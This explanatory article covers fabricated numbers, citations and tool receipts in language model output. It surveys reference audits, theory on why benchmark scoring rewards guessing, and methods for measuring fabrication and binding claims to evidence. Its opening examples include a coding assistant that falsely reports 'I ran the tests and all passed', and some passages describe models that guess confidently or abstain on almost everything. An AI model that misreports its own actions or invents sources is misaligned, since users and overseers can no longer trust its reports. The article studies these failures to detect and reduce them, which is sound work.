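# Fabricated Numbers, Citations and Receipts in Language Model Output, and How to Bind Claims to Evidence

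## What fabricated numbers, citations and receipts are

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, search assistants and coding tools, write by continuing text. They sometimes fabricate, meaning they state a specific value, source or event that nothing in their input or in the world supports. Fabrication is usually called "hallucination", but people also use that word for misreadings and ordinary mistakes.

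Three hypothetical examples show the range of fabrication. An analyst gives a model a company's annual report and asks for revenue in the Nordic countries. The report contains only one revenue figure, for the whole group, but the model answers "€61.4 million". A student asks for research on soil moisture in almond orchards, and the model cites a 2021 article that doesn't exist, complete with two authors, a journal, a volume and a page range. A programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a function, and the assistant edits the file and adds "I ran the tests and all passed", although it ran no tests.

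Each of these answers looks like a correct one. The revenue figure has a decimal place, and the sentence about the tests is word for word what the assistant would write after a real run. Reading more carefully doesn't help much, so a person or a program has to check the answers against the evidence.

### Terms

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and it selects each new token based on the ones before it. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. They determine how likely the model is to select each token, and their count is the usual measure of the model's size. A small language model has up to about 30 billion parameters, few enough to run on one well-equipped personal computer.

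A model can only produce text, so to search a database or run a test suite it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a program and its inputs. The surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The software can also keep a record of the call and its result, called a receipt, and can sign it so that later changes can be detected. The coding assistant in the example produced a fabricated receipt, which is a claim of an action that no record supports.

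A schema is a formal description of the fields an output must have and the values each may take. For the analyst's question, it might require a number, a currency and a year. A locator is the part of the output that identifies where the evidence is, such as a document and page, a character range, a database key or a receipt number. Evidence binding means attaching each claim to specific evidence that software can look up and compare. If the analyst's schema had required a page number next to the revenue figure, a short program could have opened that page, searched it for 61.4 and found nothing. Without that check, the page number would have given little protection, since a model can invent a page number as easily as a revenue figure.

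### Errors that resemble fabrication

Many wrong answers are based on a real source, and they need different remedies from fabricated ones. The simplest case is misreading. For example, an annual report prints revenue for 2023 and 2024 in adjacent columns, and the model gives the 2023 figure as the one for 2024. A search of the report finds that number, even though it is for the wrong year.

A reference can also point to a real publication but get its details wrong. Badalova and Mayr assembled a test set of such errors in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), including incorrect titles, mismatched authors and journals, and wrong or dead DOIs (the permanent identifiers that publishers register for articles). These errors are common enough to distort any count of fabricated references that includes them. In a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder, summarised in the review article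 *AI-assisted peer review*, 18% of GPT-4's citations were fabricated, and 24% of its citations to real works contained substantive errors.

A reference that pairs real authors with an invented title, or an invented title with another paper's DOI, could be called either badly corrupted or fabricated. The two large audits described below count a reference as nonexistent if no publication has its title, whoever the listed authors are. This is a convention, but a workable one, because a reader who has the right title can usually find the work and correct the other details.

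A model can also cite a real source, with every detail of the reference correct, that does not support the claim. It might give the almond-orchard student a real article on soil moisture and attribute to it an effect that the researchers never measured. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe this error as more prevalent than invented titles and harder to detect.

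### How common fabricated references are

Nobody can count the invented revenue figures in the world's documents, because the records needed to check them are scattered and often private. Invented references are easier to count, because each reference is a separate item and a program can look up millions of them in public databases, which index most of the scholarly literature.

Zhao and colleagues did this for 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host manuscripts that have mostly not yet passed peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. They extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then discarded unmatched entries that were unlikely to be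 academic works and corrected badly parsed titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search on Google Scholar found some of these.

Many of the titles still unmatched belonged to real references. Obscure publications and formatting errors had produced a small, steady number of unmatched titles before ChatGPT existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the unmatched rate from before the spread of language models as the baseline error rate and counted only the excess above it, without judging whether any single reference was fabricated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Their estimate of 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025 assumes that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

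Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026 on fabricated references in biomedical papers. They covered about 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, from January 2023 to February 2026, and checked the 97.1 million references that carried an identifier. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. For each identifier, the team fetched the registered record from PubMed or Crossref, the registry behind most DOIs, and compared it with the reference printed in the citing paper. They filtered out harmless discrepancies, then searched four databases for the references that still didn't match. They classified a reference as an error if they found it under a different identifier, and as fabricated if it appeared in none of the databases.

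Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Press reports sometimes confuse two rates from this audit. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose roughly tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to about 57 in early 2026. The often-repeated "12-fold" increase refers to fabricated references, not to papers containing them. One paper in 277 is about 36 papers per 10,000, and the second rate is higher because some papers contain several fabricated references.

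Both teams sampled PubMed Central, but their results there differ about twentyfold. At the end of 2025 the Topaz audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The team could check about 39 references per paper, so the rate was about 0.013%, compared with the 0.27% estimated by Zhao and colleagues. The likeliest explanation is that the Topaz audit included only references with an identifier. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so many fabrications were probably excluded before the checking began. According to a summary in Practical Neurology, the validation estimated precision, the share of flagged references that were truly fabricated (91%, according to CIDRAP), but not recall, the share of all fabricated references that the audit caught. The audit's total of 4,046 is thus a low count, though its cases were fairly well checked. Zhao and colleagues consider their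 larger estimate a lower bound too, since their test checks only titles and allows for misspellings.

Neither audit proves that a language model wrote every one of these references. People can invent references unaided, and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or shoddy manuscripts) have reason to. Topaz and colleagues found one pair of authors at the core of 11 papers in a single surgical journal, with 15 fabricated references between them, which fits a paper mill. They also say that changes in journal indexing may have contributed to the rise. There is a fair amount of evidence that language models contributed, but it is circumstantial. Both teams date the steepest increase from mid-2024, about when papers written with the new tools would have started to reach print. Zhao and colleagues also found more nonexistent references in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts bear more signs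 of machine-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same relation held across individual papers. Language models are therefore the most plausible main cause of the increase, though this doesn't establish the origin of any particular reference.

Both teams found the bad references spread across many papers, with few in each. Of the 2,810 papers in the Topaz audit, 2,564 had only one or two, so spot checks can easily miss them. A reviewer who looks up five random entries in a list of fifty with one fabrication has a one in ten chance of finding it. Topaz and colleagues describe the fabrications as specific to the topic, correctly formatted and credited to real researchers, so they don't look odd. Existing safeguards let most of them through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv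 preprints with unmatched references into journals and found 85.3% of those references still in the published versions.

Hallucinations also appear in court filings. Legal scholar Damien Charlotin's database of them had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, though the quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of the year to 376 in the third quarter (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

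### Three separate tests

The legal cases also show why checking a citation takes more than looking up the source. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* sorts the errors by type, including "Fabricated" (the cited decision does not exist), "False Quotes" (the decision exists but does not contain the quoted words) and "Misrepresented" (the decision exists but does not support the filing's claim about it). Its entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which two lawyers relied on ChatGPT, lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

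Those categories correspond to three questions about any claim with evidence attached: whether the evidence exists, whether it contains the stated value or quoted words, and whether it supports the claim. Evidence can pass one of these tests and fail the next. In LawDistrict's breakdown of 3,609 errors in court filings, which appears in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), 53% were nonexistent cases, 20% were false quotations and 26% were misrepresented decisions. The exact split deserves some caution because it is one organisation's own analysis. If it is roughly right, a program that checked only whether each cited case exists would miss nearly half of the errors.

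The existence test works only if the record comes from somewhere other than the model. When the court in *Mata* questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. Scholarly databases now have a milder version of this problem. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and appear only because other papers cite them. Their procedure accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so an invented title will pass if enough authors copy it.

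For the analyst's question, the existence test checks whether the annual report has the page the model cites, and the containment test checks whether 61.4 appears on that page. Together they make up the source check, and software can do both by exact lookup. But 61.4 could appear on that page as the group's marketing spending, in which case the source check would pass even though the answer is wrong. Catching this error requires a support check, which establishes what the number on the page refers to. String comparison can't do this because it depends on the meaning of the text.

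The coding assistant's claim divides in the same way. A receipt for a test run may exist, and it may contain the line "all passed". But if the test ran before the assistant edited the function, the receipt doesn't support the claim that the repaired code works.

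## Why language models invent, and where size matters

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. That text contains millions of revenue figures, references and test reports, so the model learns very well what these look like. But it can learn a particular figure only if that figure appears in the text, and it usually has to appear more than once.

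In the analyst's example, the model has to continue a sentence like "Revenue in the Nordic countries was". A currency sign is almost certain to come next, and "million" a few tokens later, because annual reports nearly always include them. If the model hasn't stored the figure, many different digits are plausible in between, and none is much more likely than the rest. The software selects one anyway because some token has to come next, and the finished "€61.4 million" doesn't show how uncertain the choice was. The model could also continue with "I don't know", but people rarely write that at this point in an annual report. The coding assistant's "I ran the tests and all passed" probably arises in the same way, because that sentence usually follows a repaired function.

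In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three answers had the requested format, but none was correct, because his birthday is in autumn.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

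Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model would invent some facts even if its training text contained no errors, and they give a lower bound on how many.

The proof starts by using a language model to sort true statements from false ones, counting a statement as true when the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. A model that sorts badly must also generate false statements. Its rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes on a test set of half true statements and half random errors. A model can sort spellings well because they follow patterns. Birthdays don't, so if the model never saw a person's birthday, nothing in the text helps it reject a wrong date.

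The next step is to estimate how many facts the model never saw. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If a naturalist catches 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday never appeared. A pretrained model should get at least about that share wrong. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

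err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of wrong responses, and sr is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for birthdays. If this number varies between questions, the bound uses the smallest. With 100 million examples, an sr of 20% and δ at zero, the bound is about 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90 percentage points, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

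The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off with their actual share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. For the same reason, a pretrained model can't avoid the bound by answering "I don't know" to every unfamiliar question. It has to match the training text, which doesn't do that.

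The theorem also assumes that the questions come from the same source as the training examples, that each fact has only one wording, and that the correct answers are random and independent of one another. The last condition fits birthdays well and company accounts less well, since Nordic revenue can't exceed the group's revenue and probably resembles last year's. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training text or several wordings per fact to raise the error rate. Partial patterns should lower it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument by Kalai and Vempala, covered an idealised case without questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

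Fabrication is still not inevitable in a finished product. Post-training can move a model away from calibration, and the bound weakens as δ grows. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answered from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

After pretraining, when developers train a model to answer questions and follow instructions, they could also teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or missing one. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing is never worse on average, even at p = 0.01. Of the ten popular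 benchmarks in their survey, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, yet its accuracy score was slightly lower. The paper also tests a simple remedy on four leading models, in which each model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who watched only the accuracy score would reject it.

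Penalties change the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The average score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). A guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the threshold in the instructions of existing benchmarks, so that a model can guess where errors are free and abstain where they are expensive.

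The arithmetic is sound, but whether it explains how models behave is less certain. Kalai and colleagues argue plausibly that developers choose data and methods based on benchmark scores, but their 2025 paper has no experiment that trains one model under two scoring rules and compares the results. Other researchers have run such experiments, with mixed results. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty and got good results at high penalties, but that a single model that had to adapt to a stated penalty responded only weakly. Che and colleagues found that training with abstention as an option can produce a model that always abstains.

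Moon tested the stated threshold on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75 all 12 scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. In the journal version's test, four much larger models also scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, though they abstained more as the threshold rose. The average abstention rate of Moon's small models instead fell by 5.5 percentage points when t rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75, but the rate still hardly changed with the threshold. Nobody had trained these models on such a scoring rule, so the results don't refute the incentive argument, but they do mean that writing a penalty into a small model's prompt won't make it decide whether to answer based on its chance of being right.

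### Which digits a model invents

A model that has to supply a number it doesn't have may still use some digits more often than others. In many real collections of numbers, such as populations and financial accounts, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d as P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9.

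Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text. They also gave six open models seven kinds of arithmetic problem whose correct answers used each digit from 0 to 9 equally often, so any excess of low digits had to come from the models. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of all digits, against an expected 10%, and 8 and 9 were scarce. The skew was stronger at the first wrong digit of a wrong answer. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a list ending "1.81, 8.26", but took 1.81 instead of 8.26.

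Shao and colleagues traced the preference to the final layers of the networks and to individual neurons, units that each push the output towards certain tokens. They scored every neuron for how strongly it favoured each digit. The scores, summed over the model, had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies of the training text. To test whether these neurons cause errors, they switched off the 0.01% that most favoured the digit 1, only while the model was writing digits. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks each.

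The digit 1 became rarer in all 16 combinations. For Mistral-7B on integer roots, its share fell from 21.6% to 10.7%. Accuracy barely changed, rising in 11 combinations and falling in four, with changes ranging from −1.42 to +1.34 points. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences, where 4.7% of answers went from wrong to right, so about 3.4% must have gone from right to wrong. The procedure also forced the model to write a digit next, which might account for some of the corrections. Shao and colleagues say that proving that training text causes the behaviour would require experiments during training.

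The test problems all have a correct answer that the model could compute, so they are only indirect evidence about invented statistics. A preference for low first digits can't explain why a model gives a figure at all, but it probably affects which figure it gives. The preference wouldn't help a reader spot a fabrication, because real revenue figures favour low first digits too.

### How references go wrong

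References are useful for studying the effect of repetition because some papers appear in the training text thousands of times and others hardly at all. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1, without a search tool, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics. The prompt told the model to leave a field empty if it was unsure. Niimi checked all 100 references by hand and found that only 15 were correct in every detail, 68 cited real papers but contained errors, and 17 matched no paper.

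Niimi used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often the training text mentions it. Among references to real papers, similarity to the true record rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). A fitted curve puts the start of reliable recall at around 90 citations. From about 1,250 citations, the model reproduced many records almost word for word. The second threshold is less secure because it is the lowest citation count in a cluster of near-perfect records. Both thresholds come from one model and one discipline.

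In the 68 partly wrong references, the model got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than any other detail. Co-authors and journal names became reliable only at around 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even above that. This is probably because people mention titles and lead authors in blogs and lectures but give page numbers only in reference lists. Even for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which has over 12,000 citations, the model gave the right title and first author but the wrong journal, volume and year.

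The year had no relation to the citation count. Niimi suggests that the model picks a year in which the topic was active. A simpler possibility is that the model often copied the year from the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a sample record dated 2023. Five of the six faulty references that Niimi prints from this test have that year.

Invented references often contain real parts. When Niimi asked for papers on a marketing technique, GPT-4.1 combined the surnames of real researchers, the opening words of a real title and the name of a real journal into an article that doesn't exist. Models can also blend famous papers. GPT-4.1 credited the inventors of generative adversarial networks with a "review" of their own method, probably because several well-known papers have nearly the same title.

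A model with no stored record may well give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday. Agrawal and colleagues had already used this in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024), where they repeatedly asked models who had written a given reference. The author lists tended to be inconsistent when the reference was invented.

The wording of the request also matters. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. They checked the references automatically against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Stricter citation requirements were associated with higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references. Documents written without such requirements more often contained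 unsupported claims instead. With 36 documents the result is only suggestive, but it fits the incentive argument, because a missing reference counts as a failure when citations are required, just as a missing answer does on a benchmark.

### What changes in a small model

Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references, against 18% for GPT-4. The two models differ in training as well as size, so the gap can't be attributed to size alone. Comparisons within one model family are more informative than comparisons between generations, because models in the same family usually have similar training.

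Model size should matter most for how many facts a model can store. The lower bound on errors from Kalai and colleagues applies to any method of training on a given text, so a larger model has the same minimum for facts that the text never states. A small model can add errors above this minimum by failing on facts that the text does contain. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old kind of model that predicts each word from the two before it. Such a model can't complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" correctly, because the pronoun is too far back. Modern small models don't have that limit, but they have fewer parameters to store rare facts. A 7-billion-parameter model would therefore probably need more repetitions than Niimi's thresholds of 90 or 1,250 citations, though Niimi tested only GPT-4.1 and notes that the thresholds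 may depend on model size.

Moon provides the nearest comparison within a model family, scoring two sizes of OLMo 2 on short factual questions at t = 0.75. The 7-billion-parameter version scored below zero, while the 32-billion-parameter version, slightly too large to count as small here, scored +0.33 points per question. The larger model also abstained more often, so its lead may come partly from better choices about when to answer.

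In most model families, the larger model is better at recognising when it doesn't know the answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) compares a smaller and a larger model in each of five families by "FC rate", which most likely stands for false commitment, or answering when the model should have abstained. At the lowest setting of a factor that the experiment varies, the larger model had the lower rate in four families. The rate fell from 0.380 to 0.127 between Qwen's 4- and 9-billion-parameter models, and from 0.337 to 0.224 between Llama's 3- and 8-billion ones. In the Ministral family it rose from 0.252 at 3 billion parameters to 0.380 at 14 billion. The smallest Ministral also had a lower rate than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma (0.279), so a buyer choosing between those two by size alone would have picked the worse one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about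 the 2025 paper, lists as a misconception the idea that only larger models have the intelligence to avoid hallucinating.

The third question is whether small models use an unknown label when the instructions offer one. Moon's "I abstain" is a label of this kind, and the abstention rates at t = 0.75 cover three families:

| Model | Threshold stated | Threshold stated, with the "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
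| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 6% | 94% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 36% | 98% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 70% | 97% |
| OLMo 3.1, 32 billion | 67% | 80% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 6% | 91% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 17% | 66% |

With the extra line, the small models use the label too indiscriminately, refusing nearly everything, including many questions they could answer. The larger models are only a little more selective. When Moon told the models how likely a given answer was to be correct, Qwen3 14B applied the threshold fairly well. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed its abstention rate by only 3.4 points. The experiment doesn't cover richer evidence labels such as "computed" or "inferred", which require a model to judge how it arrived at a value.

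How often these models abstain depends more on training than on size. With the threshold alone, OLMo 3 7B abstained on 70% of the questions and Tulu 3 8B on 4%, though they are almost the same size. The largest gap in abstention between two sizes of one family was 30 points, for OLMo 2. Abstaining often doesn't ensure a good score, as OLMo 3 7B still scored below zero.

Moon also followed the four small models through their later training. Training them to produce the answers people prefer raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions in all four, by 9 points on average, while accuracy stayed almost the same.

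Further training can also improve a small model's decisions about when to answer. Moon fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on about 2,300 questions to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At t = 0.75, a threshold absent from the training examples, its average score rose from −0.054 to +0.088. OLMo 3 7B, trained the same way, did no better than a model that never answers.

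## How to measure fabrication

A model's size alone is a poor predictor of how often it will invent something, so anyone building on a small model has to test it on the task at hand. They should run a baseline test before trying any fix, so that they can tell later whether a new prompt or schema helped.

### Choosing the test items

A baseline needs items whose right answers the tester already knows. For the annual-report task, a person could copy the Nordic revenue out of fifty reports by hand, but that is slow, and the model may have seen published reports in training. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) describes software that avoids both problems. It fills a database with invented facts, such as the parties, dates and rents of a set of leases, and then uses templates to turn those facts into documents. The database serves as the answer key,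 and a new random seed produces documents that no model has seen. Roig claims only that a system that fails on such documents will also fail on real ones, so passing the test doesn't show that a system will succeed on real documents.

The test also needs items that the source can't answer, because any specific answer to those is a fabrication. Roig asks about entities that appear nowhere in the documents and about details that a particular document leaves out. Another way to create such items is to remove the evidence from ordinary ones. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) gave models support tickets that listed the length and priority of a customer's call but stated that the audio was not transcribed, then asked about the customer's mood. Each ticket also had a version with the transcript, to distinguish models that declined only when the evidence was missing from overly cautious models that declined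 both versions.

A tester could make similar pairs from annual reports by deleting the Nordic figure everywhere it appears, including in charts and the chairman's letter. The figure must also be impossible to recover by subtracting the other regions from the group total, or a correct calculation will count as a fabrication. For the coding assistant, the tester could similarly remove the command that runs the tests, so that any report of passing tests is false.

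Test documents should be as long as the ones the model will handle in real use. Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) applies the database method to 35 models with publicly downloadable weights. GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7% of the unanswerable questions when the documents were 32,000 tokens long, and to 72% at 200,000. Llama 3.2 3B went from 42% to 57% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. A few models improved, including Llama 3.1 8B (from 40% to 32%), so a tester can't simply add a correction for length.

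### Four rates to report

- Fabrication rate: the share of unanswerable items for which the system gives a specific answer.
- Error rate: the share of answerable items for which it gives a wrong answer.
- Omission rate: the share of answerable items for which the model says "unknown" or leaves the field empty.
- Coverage: the share of answerable items for which the system returns an accepted answer, right or wrong.

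In a baseline without checks, coverage is 100% minus the omission rate. Once software rejects answers, coverage can fall even if the model omits nothing.

Any of these rates can mislead by itself. A system that always says "unknown" has fabrication and error rates of zero, but its coverage is also zero. A test with only answerable items misleads in the other direction, because it doesn't measure how often a model fabricates answers to unanswerable questions. In Roig's results for the shortest documents, Qwen3 4B (the 2507 version) found 88.2% of the facts in a single document and Qwen3 Coder 30B-A3B, another small model, found 89.8%. But Qwen3 4B fabricated answers to 25.9% of the unanswerable questions, and Qwen3 Coder to 40.3%. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B found 90.0% of the facts and fabricated answers to 53.0% of the unanswerable questions. Roig works for a company, Kamiwaza AI, but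 has released the raw model outputs so that others can check the scoring.

With separate rates, evaluators can also estimate how often a model will fabricate in use. If a model fabricates on 25% of unanswerable items and one real question in ten is unanswerable, about 2.5% of all questions will get an invented answer. A single rate from a test where half the items are unanswerable would greatly overstate the problem.

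### Changing one thing and scoring by program

A comparison is informative only if everything else stays the same, including the model version, documents, questions and settings. Usman kept the input and question fixed and changed only the answer format, so any difference beyond chance must have come from the format.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) has a flawed control. Naser tested whether models produce references without being asked for them, found none in 3,030 responses, and concluded that the request causes the fabrication. But the control prompt, given in the appendix, told the models not to cite any papers. The result shows that the models followed this instruction. It doesn't show what they would do if the prompt didn't mention citations.

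Temperature, which controls how randomly the model selects each token, also needs to stay fixed. Roig compared four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Zero, which many developers use in the hope of reducing fabrication, gave the lowest fabrication rate in only 47% of them. At higher temperatures, answers vary between runs, so the tester should run each item several times.

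If the output has a fixed format that permits "unknown", a few lines of code can score it, because any other value on an unanswerable item is a fabrication. Prose needs a person or a second model to judge it. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall, uses a model to grade each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not answered, which keeps abstentions separate from errors. Model judges don't always agree, though. When Usman had two of them check the same prose answers for fabrication, they agreed on 93%.

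A scoring program also has to distinguish a missing record from a failed search. The citation audit in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, counts an identifier as fabricated if the database has no such record, but excludes lookups that failed temporarily. Saving every output lets the tester correct such rules later. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of genome-design tools for language models, comes with 448 saved transcripts from its fabrication test, so anyone can rescore them under a different rule without rerunning the models.

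### How often models invent references

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, the Columbia group behind the *Lancet* audit, also tested models directly in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published papers and asked the models, without web search, to supply the missing reference, including its authors, journal, year and an identifier. A program looked up each title in four databases, and the researchers reviewed the possible matches by hand.

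They called a reference verifiable if the title belonged to a real paper and an identifier led to that paper, and a partial match if only the title was real. It was fabricated if they found no paper with the title. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated, with rates for individual models from 10.2% to 98.4%. The table gives the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all responses:

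| Model | Verifiable | Partial match | Fabricated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 0.0 | 1.6 | 98.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 7.5 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.8 | 9.6 | 89.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 8.4 | 89.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.9 | 11.0 | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 52.1 |

The first three, all small open-weight models, fabricated about nine in ten references or more and almost never declined. Qwen3-32B, just above the size limit, did hardly any better. Mistral Small, whose size the study doesn't give, fabricated 71.4% of its references. For every developer with models of several sizes, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references.

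Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest fabrication rate partly because it declined more than half of the requests. It fabricated 21.3% of the references it did supply, compared with about 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which nearly always answered and produced more than twice as many verifiable references. Ranking models by fabrication rate alone is reasonable only if refusals matter little to the user.

Pooled rates can hide even larger differences. For the five models first released in 2026, Topaz and colleagues give a combined fabrication rate of 35.3%, but the individual rates were 10.2%, 14.5%, 18.5%, 40.2% and 71.4%. Mistral Small produced about half of the group's fabricated responses. Weighting each model equally would lower the average to 31.0%.

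A model that rarely fabricates references can still get their details wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 produced verifiable references about 77% of the time, but Opus 4.6 got every detail right in 54.6% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 19.9%, mainly because Sonnet often got the list of authors wrong.

For 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was a fabrication that the group had found in print, so there may be no real paper that fits. A reference counts as verifiable if it exists, even if it doesn't support the passage.

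### References that a program can't resolve

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models to write a paragraph with references on each of 144 research questions. Each model answered under five sets of instructions. The baseline asked for five references. The second also limited the publication years, mostly to recent ones. The third asked for a survey of the field with eight references. The fourth told the model not to claim access to its training documents, and the fifth combined all the restrictions. The models couldn't search and ran at temperature zero.

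A program then compared each of the 17,443 citations with candidates from Crossref and Semantic Scholar and gave the best match a score:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap between the authors' surnames, y the agreement of the years, and v the similarity of the journal or conference names. The program labelled a citation "existing" if s was at least 0.85 and "fabricated" if s was below 0.60 or it found no candidate. Anything in between was "unresolved". The table shows the percentage of existing citations:

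| Instructions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1 | 23.5 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Limited years | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Survey | 47.5 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| No claim of access | 34.9 | 17.5 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| All combined | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Limiting the years did more damage than any other single restriction. Nearly all the references had a year inside the limits, so a program that checked only whether the model had followed the instruction would have accepted them. The survey request helped Claude Sonnet and hurt both small models. It also raised the number of references from five to eight, so the survey format may not be the only cause.

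The unresolved citations are the main problem for measurement. They made up 36% to 61% of the total, depending on the model and instructions. For Llama 3.1 8B at baseline, the program labelled 36.9% of citations fabricated and 56.3% unresolved. Even if every other label is right, the true fabrication rate could therefore be from 36.9% to 93.2%.

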